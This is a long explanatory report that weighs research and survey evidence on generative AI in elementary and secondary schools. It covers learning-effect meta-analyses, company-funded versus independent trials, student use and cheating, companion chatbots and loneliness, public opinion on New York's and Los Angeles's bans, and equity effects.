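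Published reviews make it hard to separate results from tests taken with AI from results of tests taken without it. Lawson and colleagues needed a special code for studies in which students had ChatGPT during the final test. Strohmaier and colleagues compare studies on 13 features, but not on whether students could use AI during the test. The share of results from unassisted tests therefore remains unclear. *Research Syntheses on AI in Education Offer Limited Educational Insights* examined the studies behind two reviews of chatbots and found that only 12 percent used standardized achievement tests and only 10 percent measured real-life outcomes such as course grades.

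In Strohmaier and colleagues' data, 71 of the 74 effects come from tests given immediately after the program, so the average is little evidence of what students remember later. Longer programs had larger effects, with an estimate of 0.39 SD after one hour of instruction and an increase of 0.14 SD with each doubling of the time. Longer programs may give AI more time to help, or they may differ in other ways, such as how much teaching comes with the AI.

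Including unpublished results would probably lower the average effect a great deal. For *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, Bartoš and colleagues collected 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses. After adjusting for publication bias, they estimated an average of 0.196 SD, about a third of the unadjusted figure, with a plausible range from zero to 0.32. They estimated that the true effect in a new study could fall anywhere from −1.5 to 1.9 SD. Because effects vary so much, the average is little help to a district choosing a particular product. The data also cover older kinds of AI, though the researchers found no substantial difference between studies published before and after 2023.

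### The best of the pooled averages

Strohmaier and colleagues' review deserves more trust than most. They exclude studies with implausible data or invented references if the authors don't answer questions, and in November they dropped one that had used another team's data without saying so. They found weak evidence against publication bias. When they adjusted for it anyway, the average effect barely changed, at 0.50 SD, but the plausible range widened to between zero and 0.72 SD.

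Even so, much of that average comes from small studies. The three largest studies, which include the Turkish experiment and the Rori trial in Ghana, included half of the participants. Their effects were 0.03, 0.15 and 0.34 SD, all well below 0.52. The Turkish figure of 0.03 averages the results for two chatbots, even though the plain one lowered exam scores and the hint version didn't.

Large studies count for so little because the model assumes that the true effect differs from study to study, so even a huge study is informative about only one setting. In a simplified version of the model, the weight of a study is

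1 ÷ (0.42² + margin²),

where 0.42 is the estimated spread of true effects in SD and "margin" is the study's standard error, roughly 2 ÷ √(number of students). A study of 1,628 students gets a weight of about 5.6 and a study of 60 gets 4.1. The larger study has 27 times as many students but only 1.4 times the influence.

The pattern is sharpest among the youngest children, the group New York's ban covers. The average effect in the 12 studies of children of primary age or younger is 0.83 SD. Ten of these studies had fewer than 100 participants, and the simple average of their effects is about 1.08 SD. The other two found effects of 0.09 and 0.34 SD. In three of the 12, only teachers or researchers used the AI, so a ban on student-facing AI wouldn't have affected what those children received.

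Across all ages, the estimated effect was 0.68 SD when both groups had a teacher and 0.09 SD when AI replaced the teacher. Strohmaier and colleagues caution that comparisons like this can't show cause and effect, because the studies differ in many other ways.

### What reviewers at Stanford and Brookings conclude

Stanford's reviewers judge studies one at a time instead of averaging their results. For their November 2026 update, Walker, Fesler and colleagues searched 868 papers released between October 2025 and June 2026 and accepted 32 as strong causal evidence. Including the earlier review, the total is now 52 papers, 42 of them on AI that students use. Five of the new student papers come from American K-12 settings, where the first review had found none.

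The reviewers conclude that AI is more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when they have it produce work for them, but that neither use helps consistently. No study yet shows whether gains last. One of the five American papers compared math problems that students could easily paste into a chatbot with graph problems that they couldn't. After ChatGPT's release, the odds of a correct answer on later supervised questions fell by about 25 percent for the easily pasted problems relative to the graph problems.

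Most of the bans don't restrict teachers' use of AI, but Walker and colleagues also give a reason to examine it more closely. In a Turkish trial with 193 teachers, students whose teachers had an AI assistant became less motivated and less confident. Their exam scores didn't change on average, but scores fell among students of the weaker teachers. Teachers mostly used the AI's materials with little revision. The better results for AI used by adults come from narrower tools such as Tutor CoPilot. According to Stanford SCALE's commentary on the bans, the strongest tutoring results came from AI that supported human tutors.

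Burns, writing for the Brookings Institution, is more hopeful. She acknowledges that many claims about generative AI "have outpaced high-quality evidence", but says the evidence "strongly supports" well-designed AI tutoring platforms and recommends keeping people involved. She bases this on four favorable trials, while the Stanford team also counts trials that found no effect. Only one of her four trials, Tutor CoPilot, involved elementary school students, and they never used the AI themselves.

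### Testing the mayor's statement

Mayor Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing that AI benefits elementary or middle school students, except for "research sponsored by the very corporations that stand to profit", according to the NYC Mayor's Office. He used this to justify a policy, so it matters whether there are studies without such sponsorship that show a benefit.

In Sierra Leone, teachers used Google's Gemini in half of their math lessons for eight weeks. Students worked in pairs toward goals their teacher had set, then discussed the work as a class. These students scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than students who had standard lessons, enough to move a median student to the 60th percentile. Stanford SCALE credits the report, *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), to Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, and lists Google as the publisher.

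The other results concern Coursemojo, an AI program for reading and writing lessons. Walker and colleagues describe two studies of sixth graders. Students who used the program scored about 8 points higher on Tennessee's state test and 10.5 points higher on Texas's than students who had ordinary English lessons.

| Study and students | Who funded, ran or supplied it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo, Tennessee, grades 6–8 | Foundations and research councils paid; Khan Academy supplied the software | 0.06 SD a year in math, which practice alone could explain |
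| NUMI, Tennessee, grades 6–8 | A foundation, research councils and J-PAL paid; the researchers built the software | No overall gain a week later; a possible gain on one type of question |
| Gemini, Sierra Leone, grades 7–8 | Google and Fab AI | 0.26 SD in math |
| LearnLM, UK, ages 13–15 | Google and Eedi | 66% right on the next topic, against 61% with human tutors; could be chance |
| Coursemojo, US, grade 6 | Walker and colleagues list no funder | Higher state test scores; no clear difference on MAP in the Texas study |
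| Rori, Ghana, grades 3–8 | The school network that created Rori ran the schools | 0.36 SD in math, with an extra hour of practice a week |
| Tutor CoPilot, US, grades 3–6 | Stanford researchers and a tutoring company | 66% of exit tickets passed, against 62%; only tutors used the AI |

The mayor's statement holds up fairly well for large trials of AI that students use themselves. The clearest gain comes from Google's trial. Rori's gain was larger, but its students also got extra practice, so it is less clear how much of the gain came from the AI. Neither of the two independently funded trials found a clear gain from the AI itself.

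Coursemojo is the hardest case for his argument. Its studies used state exams, a demanding measure, and each had more than 2,000 students. But nobody assigned students to the program at random, so the schools or teachers who chose it may have been better to begin with. Whether these studies fall under his exception also depends on who paid for them.

Taken literally, though, his statement is too strong. Tutor CoPilot helped children in grades 3 to 6 pass more of their lesson quizzes, although he could fairly reply that his ban doesn't cover AI used only by tutors. All 12 studies with young children in Strohmaier and colleagues' review also found at least a small positive effect. One, a study of chatbots for children with dyslexia, reported a gain of 1.28 SD in arithmetic word problems among 83 primary students. The review doesn't list funders, but technology companies are unlikely to have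 paid for all of these studies. A more defensible claim is that no large, independently funded trial has clearly shown that elementary or middle school students learn more because they use generative AI.

### What company funding changes

A company can influence a study's result without falsifying anything. It can compare its product with a weak alternative, choose a test that closely matches what the product teaches, or run several trials and publish only the best. In the invented example above, a company that ran all five term-long studies and released only the one with an effect of 0.2 SD would mislead readers about its product, even if it reported that study accurately.

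Outsiders can check for most of this if a company publishes its plan in advance, as Eedi did for its second trial. The results of that trial are now overdue. For the trial in Sierra Leone, a school district should ask how Google assigned students to the two kinds of lessons, who wrote and marked the test, and whether an independent team can repeat the result. If the answers are good, Google's involvement doesn't make the 0.26 SD gain less real, though an American school might still see a different effect.

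Independently funded research can also be poor, as the flawed meta-analyses show. Williamson worries in the NEPC essay that so much poor academic research will leave technology companies as the main trusted source of evidence on AI in schools. If a city ignored every company-backed study, it would have little evidence for grades K to 8 beyond the Tennessee trials and some small experiments. New York also has a stake in the results of its high school pilots because it chose the five programs.

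## What surveys say about students' use of AI

In the spring of 2026, 70 percent of American teenagers said they used AI for schoolwork, according to Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). A quarter of those users, or about 18 percent of all teenagers, said their uses included copying an answer from AI unchanged. This kind of copying seems to have hurt students in the Turkish experiment.

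### How many students use AI, and for what

Estimates vary with the date of the survey and with what the pollster counts as AI. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from fall 2025 in which 54 percent of teenagers said they had at some point used AI chatbots to "get help with schoolwork". *Students Are Worried That AI Will Hurt Their Critical Thinking Skills* (Prothero, 2026) reports results from RAND, a research organization that asks a national panel of young people about AI and homework. Between May and December 2025, the share using AI for homework rose from 30 to 46 percent in middle school and from 49 to 60 percent in high school.

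The best source on younger children is Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a census of ages 9 to 17. It reports that 86 percent of children used AI, but its definition of AI is so broad that a child who reads an AI summary in search results counts as a user.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Used it for schoolwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, September–October 2025 | 1,458 teenagers aged 13–17 | Chatbots, ever | 54% |
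| RAND, December 2025 | Middle and high school students | AI for homework | 46% and 60% |
| Common Sense Media census, March 2026 | 1,204 children aged 9–17 | Any AI, including search summaries, ever | About 60% at ages 9–12, 81% at 13–15 and 86% at 16–17 |
| Common Sense Media schoolwork survey, April–May 2026 | 1,017 teenagers aged 13–17 | A website or app that "simulates human intelligence" | 70% |

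The census percentages in the table are for all children of each age, not just those who use AI. Among children aged 9 to 12, whom New York's ban mostly covers, 58 percent had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and about 32 percent used some form of AI for schoolwork at least once a week.

In Pew's survey, 48 percent of teenagers had used chatbots to research a topic for school, 43 percent to solve a math problem and 35 percent to edit their writing. In Common Sense Media's schoolwork survey, 63 percent of AI users got answers from it, whether or not they then corrected or reworded them, and 77 percent used it in ways that didn't involve getting an answer, such as brainstorming or checking finished work. At least 40 percent must therefore have done both.

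The survey didn't measure how often students did each of these things, so a student who copied a single answer counts the same as one who copies every night. On heavy use, Pew found that one teenager in ten did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, and that the share was higher in poorer households.

Students mostly use general chatbots. In the schoolwork survey, 68 percent of users chose tools like ChatGPT or Gemini, and 14 percent used tutors such as Khanmigo. The experiments with answer-giving chatbots therefore reflect ordinary use better than the trials of guided tutors do.

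### Phones and school laptops

The surveys have better figures on which devices students use for AI than on where they use them. In the census, 78 percent of children who used AI did so on their own phone, computer or tablet, 44 percent on a school device and 26 percent on a shared family device. Students can bring their phones to school and take school laptops home, so these figures don't show how much use happens at home.

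Surveys show that school devices matter more for younger children's use of AI. Among AI users aged 9 to 12, 64 percent used their own device and 47 percent used a school device, while 94 percent of those aged 16 and 17 used their own. Blocking AI on school devices should affect a fifth grader more than a high school senior. Of the teenagers who had run into a block, 59 percent said they switched to a personal device.

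### Cheating

Pew asked teenagers how often, as far as they knew, students at their school used chatbots to cheat. Fifty-nine percent said at least somewhat often, including 34 percent who said very or extremely often. Because the question is about other people, the answers don't show how many students cheat. If 50 students in a school of 1,000 cheated every week and talked about it, all 1,000 could truthfully answer "somewhat often", even if the other 950 never cheated.

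Asking students about their own cheating has a different problem because they disagree about what counts as cheating. For most tasks, a majority of RAND's respondents did not consider using AI to be cheating, and only 45 percent thought that getting homework answers from it was. *Teens Say They Should Be Able to Use AI to Complete Assignments* (Klein, 2026) reports that in a November 2025 survey of 1,100 children aged 12 to 17, 52 percent called using AI for assignments innovative and 34 percent called it unethical. A question that describes the behavior, like the one about using an answer as it is, doesn't depend on how students define cheating.

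Students may not admit to copying. Pew reached teenagers through their parents, and more than a fifth of eligible households dropped out because a parent didn't consent. Some teenagers who took part may have worried that a parent would see their answers. The share of students who copy is probably higher than the surveys suggest.

Usage records don't depend on students answering honestly, but they are incomplete. The Century Foundation's *Americans Are United Against the Tech Takeover of Public Schools* (2026) reports that Securly, an online safety company, analyzed data from more than 1,300 school districts and found that about one in five student interactions with generative AI involved cheating, self-harm, bullying or other problem behavior. That figure can't be compared with the 25 percent of users who take answers unchanged, because it is a share of interactions rather than students and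 combines cheating with much rarer and more serious behavior. Securly's data also come from school technology, while most students use AI on their own devices.

Many teachers think AI is already doing harm. Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students’ critical thinking* (2026) reports that, in an April and May poll of 545 K-12 teachers, 55 percent saw AI as mostly a shortcut for students, 57 percent said it made students' knowledge harder to assess, and 59 percent said it was eroding trust between students and teachers. About two in five were assigning more handwritten work, and the same share were assigning more work in class. The distrust affects students too, with 64 percent of high schoolers in RAND's survey worried about being falsely or unfairly accused of cheating with AI.

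### Weaker thinking and dependence

Students have become more worried about AI even as they use it more. The share of middle schoolers concerned that AI was harming their critical thinking rose from 48 percent in February 2025 to 68 percent in December, and among high schoolers it rose from 55 to 65 percent. Heather Schwartz of RAND cautioned that believing in the harm doesn't prove it. CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework* (2026) reports that 78 percent of students who didn't use AI believed in the harm, compared with 60 percent of those who did. Worry may keep some students away from AI, or using it may reassure them.

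In the schoolwork survey, 66 percent of users agreed that AI helped them understand their work and not just finish it faster, while 39 percent felt they were missing out on learning. The 66 percent figure is weak evidence that AI helps students learn, because students in the Turkish and English experiments misjudged how much a chatbot had helped them.

Common Sense Media's census counted three signs of dependence: finding it hard to give up AI for a month, having trouble with homework without it, and sometimes feeling that AI "understands me better than most people do". Among AI users, 25 percent of those aged 9 to 12 and 36 percent of those aged 16 and 17 reported at least one. This is a low bar, since a teenager who says a month without AI would be "somewhat hard" counts as showing dependence. The homework question is narrower and more useful for schools. Of the children who used AI for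 schoolwork, 16 percent had trouble starting or finishing homework without it, rising to 28 percent among daily users.

Children who struggle at school use AI more. In the census, 56 percent of those who found it hard to focus on assignments used AI for schoolwork at least weekly, compared with 45 percent of the others. AI may have weakened their concentration, or they may have turned to it because they were already struggling.

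In a survey for the 2024–25 school year by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights nonprofit, half of students said that using AI in class made them feel less connected to their teachers, according to Stateline's *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble*. This finding supports Mayor Mamdani's argument about human connection, though it doesn't show that students got less of their teachers' time.

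### Rules and lessons about AI

The results of two surveys taken two months apart differed widely on whether schools had explained their rules on AI. In the March census, 86 percent of children aged 13 to 15 and 78 percent of those aged 16 and 17 said their school or a teacher had told them that year what they should and shouldn't use AI for. In the schoolwork survey, only 44 percent of teenagers said a teacher had ever discussed this in class.

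The wording probably explains much of the gap. A letter from the principal counts as communication from a school but not as a discussion in class. The second survey also asked teenagers to select all that applied from a list, and people often tick fewer items that way than they would agree to if asked about each one separately.

Both surveys found that schools had taught less about safety and accuracy than about rules. In the census, 42 percent of children aged 9 to 12 had heard from their school how to tell whether information from AI was accurate, and 26 percent of teenagers in the schoolwork survey had discussed this with a teacher in class.

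In the schoolwork survey, 35 percent of students didn't know or understand their school's rules on AI, 33 percent said their school allowed AI and they understood the rules, 23 percent said their school banned it, and 9 percent thought there were no rules. The students answered months before New York and Los Angeles announced their moratoriums. Teachers gave similar answers, with 33 percent telling Ipsos that their school had a formal policy on student use.

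### Companion chatbots

New York bars companion chatbots in every grade, but nobody has a firm figure for how many students use them. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) gives a very high estimate. In the same survey, 52 percent used companions at least a few times a month and 13 percent daily, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. A few months later, Pew found that 16 percent of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice.

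Teenagers' habits can't have changed that much in a few months, so the definitions must account for most of the difference. According to Robb, who co-wrote the 2025 survey, its description covered chatting about "your day, interests, or anything on your mind" and role-playing with fictional characters, so a teenager who had once asked a chatbot to talk like Darth Vader could reasonably say yes.

In the census, 29 percent of AI users aged 9 to 12 had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI, which is about 23 percent of all children that age. But when asked whom they would talk to first about their feelings, 56 percent of all children in the census chose a trusted adult, 32 percent a friend and 5 percent a chatbot. Parents seem to share the city's unease, since only 18 percent of those in Pew's survey would be OK with their teenager getting emotional support from a chatbot.

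A Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33 percent had used AI as a companion. Gault (2026) reports in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that about 93 percent of respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so most of those who had used AI as a companion must also have had such a friendship.

People may also use chatbots for support without thinking of them as companions. In a Stanford study of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot characters, fewer than 12 percent of users named companionship as their main reason for using it, but more than 80 percent of the conversations they donated to the researchers involved seeking emotional or social support (Shimabukuro, 2026). By contrast, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research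 that found relationships and personal reflection came up in only 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages. Many people could have confided in ChatGPT once or twice without raising that share much.

### Why the link with loneliness doesn't show a cause

In the census, 54 percent of children who used AI daily felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33 percent of those who used it less than monthly or never. Among AI users, 45 percent of those who were often or sometimes lonely had discussed their feelings with AI, compared with 31 percent of the rest.

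The difference in use between lonely teenagers and others doesn't show that chatbots make children lonely. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely, that companion chatbots have no effect on loneliness, and that lonely teenagers are more likely to try one, at the rates just given (45 percent versus 31 percent). Loneliness would still be more common among teenagers who had tried a chatbot than among those who hadn't.

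| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a companion chatbot | 180 | 186 | 49% |
| Don't use one | 220 | 414 | 35% |

In this example, loneliness is 14 percentage points more common among users, even though the chatbots had no effect on loneliness. The table would look the same if 366 teenagers had taken up a chatbot out of curiosity, 128 of them (35 percent) had already been lonely, and using it had made another 52 lonely, for a total of 180. A third factor could also produce the same table. A teenager who has just changed schools may have fewer friends and more empty evenings, and so be both lonelier and more likely to use a chatbot.

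Following people over time shows whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) describes a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. The researchers also tracked major life events, which helps test other explanations, such as a change of school. Talking to chatbots did not make people less lonely, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026).

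In an experiment, Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group and spent more time with people in person. If stopping had no effect, a difference in loneliness this large would arise by chance about 3 times in 100. Some in the two-week group said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

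This experiment is evidence that AI can cause some loneliness, but most participants used AI mainly for productivity rather than companionship. They also gave it up entirely, whereas a school ban leaves students free to use it in the evening. No comparable experiment has tested companion chatbots on schoolchildren.

### What parents, teachers and voters think of bans

In July 2026, YouGov asked 2,000 parents of school-age children whether they would support a policy "to pause the introduction of AI into schools". According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (2026), 75 percent supported it and 25 percent opposed it. Those figures total 100 percent, so parents apparently couldn't answer "not sure", as 11 to 23 percent did when Pew asked about particular uses of chatbots.

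However, Beecher Local's *Survey* (2026) found that 60 percent of parents supported using AI in classrooms, in monthly polls of about 1,300 parents between March and May. If both figures hold for parents in general, at least 35 percent support both using AI in classrooms and pausing it. These views can be compatible. A parent might want schools to use AI only after checking it, or might think that pausing its "introduction" wouldn't affect tools already in use.

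Most parents also want schools to teach students about AI. National Parents Union's *National Parent Poll* (2026) found in May that 63 percent wanted their child's school to focus on teaching students to use AI effectively, while only about one in eight wanted schools to avoid AI altogether. *How Do Parents Want Schools to Handle AI?* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports that in an earlier poll for the same group, eight in ten parents wanted more "guardrails", which could mean anything from a one-page policy to a total ban. Most teachers want AI taught too, despite their worries about it. In the Ipsos poll, 78 percent said responsible use should be part of the curriculum.

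In May, the Century Foundation asked 2,002 registered voters to choose among three approaches to classroom technology and AI. Forty-nine percent chose keeping them to a minimum under government rules, 28 percent chose embracing proven tools under government rules, and 23 percent chose letting schools decide. The foundation combines the first two groups to report that 77 percent want rules. Someone who favors AI in schools could just as correctly combine the last two and report that 51 percent would let schools embrace it or choose for themselves.

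Voters' support for students using AI depends on the use. Change Research's *80% Support Banning or Restricting Phones in Schools* (2026) found in July that 63 percent supported students using AI to understand a topic, 49 percent supported brainstorming with it, and 12 percent supported having it write assignments or produce answers. An older poll included an argument for keeping AI out of schools in its question. According to The Center Square's *Poll*, 68 percent of likely voters agreed that schools should keep AI out because "it makes cheating too easy".

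None of these questions includes a grade limit, an end date or exceptions for students with disabilities. So the 75 percent who would support a pause might include parents who think New York's rule is too strict for eighth graders and others who think Los Angeles is wrong to block AI for seniors.

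## Who gains and who loses when AI is allowed or banned

Opponents of banning AI in schools say a ban widens the gap between richer and poorer students, while supporters of a ban say AI in classrooms widens it.

Opponents of a ban point out that a district controls only its own classrooms, devices and accounts, and that private schools set their own rules. When a district blocks AI, a student whose parents pay for a chatbot, own a recent laptop and understand the tools can still use AI at home, but a student whose only computer belongs to the district cannot. This was part of Jean-Claude Brizard's objection to New York's rule.

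Opponents of classroom AI argue that because software costs far less than human tutoring, poorer districts may buy programs while richer ones hire tutors. Even if both buy the same program, students who already do well may benefit more from it.

The two arguments are about different kinds of inequality: unequal access, where one student can open a tool and another can't, and unequal use, where both can open it but one asks for an explanation and the other copies the answer. A school can do a lot about unequal access by handing out laptops and accounts, but that does little about unequal use.

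Both arguments also assume that AI helps the students who have it. If a student mainly copies answers, as many did in the Turkish experiment, a better chatbot at home is a disadvantage.

### Who has AI at home

Differences in basic access have shrunk. A writer in the magazine The Argument says that nearly every desk in American classrooms has a laptop. At home, 97 percent of children aged 3 to 18 had internet access in 2021, according to NCES, though about 4 percent had it only through a smartphone. A phone is enough to get answers from a chatbot, but it is poorly suited to drafting an essay and comparing the draft with the chatbot's comments.

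In surveys, some disadvantaged groups of teenagers report using AI for schoolwork more than their peers do. In fall 2024, the Pew Research Center found that 31 percent of Black teenagers and 31 percent of Hispanic teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, compared with 22 percent of white teenagers. A year later, Pew found that teenagers in poorer households were more likely to do all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help. Some of them may be using it in place of a tutor their parents can't afford. Others may be copying its answers, which would mean that students who already get less help at home are also getting less practice.

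A paid chatbot subscription, typically about $20 a month, provides stronger models and higher usage limits. That probably matters little for seventh-grade algebra, which the free versions handle well, and more for a high school senior's research or programming project. The free versions also mostly give answers, so a family that pays nothing may find it harder to get a tutor that withholds them.

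It is not obvious that a ban widens the gap between richer and poorer students. If a richer student uses AI productively for 60 minutes a week at home, a poorer student does so for 20, and school adds 20 minutes for each, then a ban leaves the difference at 40 minutes but raises the ratio from 2:1 to 3:1.

| | Richer student | Poorer student | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School allows AI | 80 minutes | 40 minutes | 40 minutes | 2 to 1 |
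| School bans AI | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 40 minutes | 3 to 1 |

If every minute of AI use is equally useful, a student with little AI time at home and a student with more lose the same amount from a classroom ban, and the gap between them doesn't change. The ban widens the gap only if the lost minutes were more useful to the student with less AI time at home.

That is plausible for learning how to use AI, because the first lesson on checking a chatbot's claims probably teaches more than the tenth. It is less clear for math practice. In the Khan Academy records, each hour of practice added about the same gain, from zero to 30 hours a year, according to Stanford University. The equity case against a ban is therefore stronger for AI literacy than for AI tutoring, and a few good lessons for every student would address much of that concern. New York's two required high school lessons are a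 small start, but they don't reach the lower grades.

### Which teachers get training

If a school allows AI, how well students use it depends partly on their teachers, and poorer districts have been slower to train teachers. In fall 2024, RAND found that 67 percent of low-poverty districts had given teachers some training on AI, compared with 39 percent of high-poverty districts. That supports the argument that classroom AI favors students who are already better off, although the figures are two years old and don't show whether the training was good.

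A pause could give poorer schools time to catch up, but only if the district pays for training during the year. Otherwise they will be just as far behind when the pause ends.

### Optional help reaches the students who need it least

In the 2020–21 school year, a school system offered its middle and high school students free, on-demand online tutoring. *The inequity of opt-in educational resources* (Robinson, Bisht and Loeb, 2025) found that only 19 percent of students ever used it without extra encouragement. The tutoring did not rely on generative AI, but the study is good evidence of what happens when a school leaves students to seek out the help it offers.

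Students who were already doing well took up the offer more often. Of those who had passed all their courses the previous fall, 23 percent logged on at least once, compared with 12 percent of the others, according to the *Supplementary Materials for The inequity of opt-in educational resources*. Girls were also more likely to log on than boys (23 percent versus 15 percent).

Students eligible for free or reduced-price lunch, a rough measure of low income, logged on at about the same rate as the rest (19 percent versus 18 percent). Oreopoulos and Low cite the study as showing that advantaged families take up more than their share of optional resources, but that is right only if "advantaged" means doing well at school. About three quarters of the students were eligible for the lunch program, and all of them attended the same school system, so the income comparison is weak evidence of how families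 in a rich suburb differ from families in a poor city.

Evidence on which students use other learning programs most is mixed. *A Causal Framework for Estimating Heterogeneous Effects of On-Demand Tutoring* (2026) cites earlier research in which more engaged students, or those facing fewer obstacles, were sometimes more likely to use voluntary tutoring. Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* reports that in Washington, DC, the heaviest users of the math program Zearn were more likely to be white or Asian and to live in high-income areas. It also notes that other studies, including one of Khan Academy, found no particular pattern.

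Robinson, Bisht and Loeb also tested a remedy by randomly assigning 4,763 students to groups in which the student, a parent, both or neither received messages encouraging the student to use the tutoring. Messages to students alone did not increase use, but messages to both student and parent raised it by 46 percent. Students who had not passed all their courses had used the tutoring least, and the messages raised the share of them who logged on by about 14 percentage points, compared with 4 or 5 points among students who had passed all their courses. This closed the gap in use between the two groups.

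Most students still never logged on, and logging on once doesn't mean a student learned anything. In The Hechinger Report's *Many schools are buying on-demand tutoring*, Carly Robinson said that telling students about a tutoring service isn't enough to make them use it. Brookings' *The good and bad of virtual on-demand tutoring* makes the broader point that making a resource available doesn't give every student access to it.

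Setting aside class time for a program should reduce this problem but doesn't remove it. In the two trials of an AI reading program, more than 80 percent of the children came from disadvantaged families, and all had scheduled sessions. Yet Robinson and colleagues found that among children working without a helper, those who used the program tended to have higher reading scores and were less likely to receive special education. They suggest that staff may have deliberately kept some children with disabilities off the program, although every child was meant to take part.

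These results complicate the equity arguments both for and against a ban. They suggest that when a school offers AI as an optional extra, its stronger students will benefit most, as critics of classroom AI expect. But using a chatbot at home is even more optional, because there is no timetable or teacher. A ban removes the supervised use that schools could direct toward struggling students and leaves home use, which depends entirely on the student and the family.

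New York's high school pilots are also optional, and each school decides whether to join. Schools with spare staff time and an enthusiastic principal are more likely to apply. The district could easily invite applications from high schools with low graduation rates or reserve places for them.

### Does personalized software help struggling students most?

Advocates of adaptive learning are more hopeful. A teacher with 28 students has to aim a lesson near the middle of the class, so a student who is two years behind follows little of it, and a student who is ahead already knows it. Software that starts each student at the right level should help both, but the one who is behind has more to gain because they were learning so little from the ordinary lesson.

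Vendors of AI tutors also promise to help weaker students most. *Computer-assisted learning in the real world*, the largest test of that promise in American schools, used the records of Khan Academy users. According to its abstract, higher-achieving students benefited most, partly because they practiced for longer and completed more skills. Oreopoulos and Low add that weaker students also gained less from each hour.

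The difference in gains between students who started with high and low scores shrank when the researchers compared them by skills mastered instead of hours spent. So a weaker student seems to gain nearly as much as a stronger one from learning a skill but takes longer to learn it. Emma Brunskill, one of the researchers, told Stanford University that teachers should therefore watch students' progress, not the time they spend. She sits on Khan Academy's research advisory board and two of her co-authors work there, but Khan Academy is unlikely to have wanted a finding that its product helps strong students most.

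A program can help every student and still widen the gap between them. Suppose two students start 1 SD apart in math. The stronger one practices for 10 hours a year and gains 0.006 SD per hour. The weaker one practices for 5 hours and gains 0.004 SD per hour. These figures are invented but close to the average in the Khan Academy records. After a year, both students have improved, but the gap between them has grown to 1.04 SD.

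| Weaker student's practice | Weaker student's gain | Stronger student's gain | Gap at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the school drops the program for both | 0 | 0 | 1.00 SD |
| 5 hours | 0.02 SD | 0.06 SD | 1.04 SD |
| 10 hours | 0.04 SD | 0.06 SD | 1.02 SD |
| 15 hours | 0.06 SD | 0.06 SD | 1.00 SD |
| 20 hours | 0.08 SD | 0.06 SD | 0.98 SD |

At 5 hours, the weaker student knows more math than without the program but has fallen further behind the other student. Dropping the program would bring the gap back to 1 SD, but both students would know less math. Whether that is fairer depends on one's values. The program is worth keeping if the aim is for every student to be able to do algebra, but if the two students are competing for the same college place, the weaker one has some reason to prefer that neither has it.

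A school can avoid this choice by getting the weaker student to practice more, as the last row of the table shows, but an adult has to make sure the practice happens. Oreopoulos and colleagues report that students at different levels of achievement gained in Indian boarding schools where a full-time supervisor protected practice time.

### What trials found for different groups

Hamilton County's trial of Khan Academy with Khanmigo is the best American evidence on which students gain from a program with an AI tutor. Oreopoulos and Low estimated its effect on math scores separately for several groups of students. The table shows the gains per term, which averaged 0.04 SD.

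| Group | Gain for the group | Gain for other students | Plausible range of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls | 0.050 SD | 0.029 SD | −0.02 to 0.06 |
| Black students | 0.035 SD | 0.043 SD | −0.05 to 0.04 |
| Hispanic students | 0.036 SD | 0.040 SD | −0.05 to 0.04 |
| Eligible for free or reduced-price meals | 0.042 SD | 0.037 SD | −0.04 to 0.05 |
| In special education | 0.040 SD | 0.038 SD | −0.06 to 0.06 |

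None of these differences is distinguishable from zero, and neither are the differences by grade or by starting score. Oreopoulos and Low note that the trial can rule out only differences larger than about 0.05 SD. That is more than the whole average gain, so one group could have gotten nearly all the benefit and another almost none. The estimates for low-income students are close to those for higher-income students, but they don't prove that the program helps both groups equally.

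The trial also included only students who were behind in math, so it can't show whether such a program would help them catch up with classmates who weren't behind. Because students rarely wrote to Khanmigo, the results are mainly about the practice exercises. If one group had learned much more from talking to the tutor, the trial probably wouldn't have detected it.

The World Bank's *Reproducibility package for From Chalkboards To Chatbots* reports that students of every ability gained from a Nigerian after-school program using Microsoft Copilot, but girls and students who started with higher scores gained most. Students from better-off families also gained more. The researchers had heard that many poorer students had little or no experience with computers, which would have slowed them down at the start. They caution that the result for girls may come from a single girls' school whose students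 were behind when the program began.

The Nigerian program raised scores across the board but widened gaps by prior achievement and family income. The same could happen in an American school, though fewer students there would be new to computers. Students who write well can also ask a chatbot better questions, and they keep that advantage even after everyone has learned to log in.

Tutor CoPilot, which gives suggestions to human tutors, had the opposite effect on inequality. Among students with less experienced tutors, it raised the share of lesson quizzes passed from 61 to 68 percent. Wang and colleagues found that the benefit shrank as tutors' experience grew. Students of inexperienced tutors with the tool did at least as well as students of more experienced tutors without it. The tool narrowed a gap between tutors rather than students, but this matters for equity wherever poorer schools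 have trouble hiring or keeping experienced staff.

Lower-performing students may also benefit more than higher-performing ones when human tutors work alongside software, according to preliminary evidence cited in *Improving Hybrid Human-AI Tutoring by Differentiating Human Tutor Roles* (Gurung, Gao and colleagues, 2026). One likely reason is that a person notices when a student has stopped trying, whereas most AI tutors wait for the student to ask.

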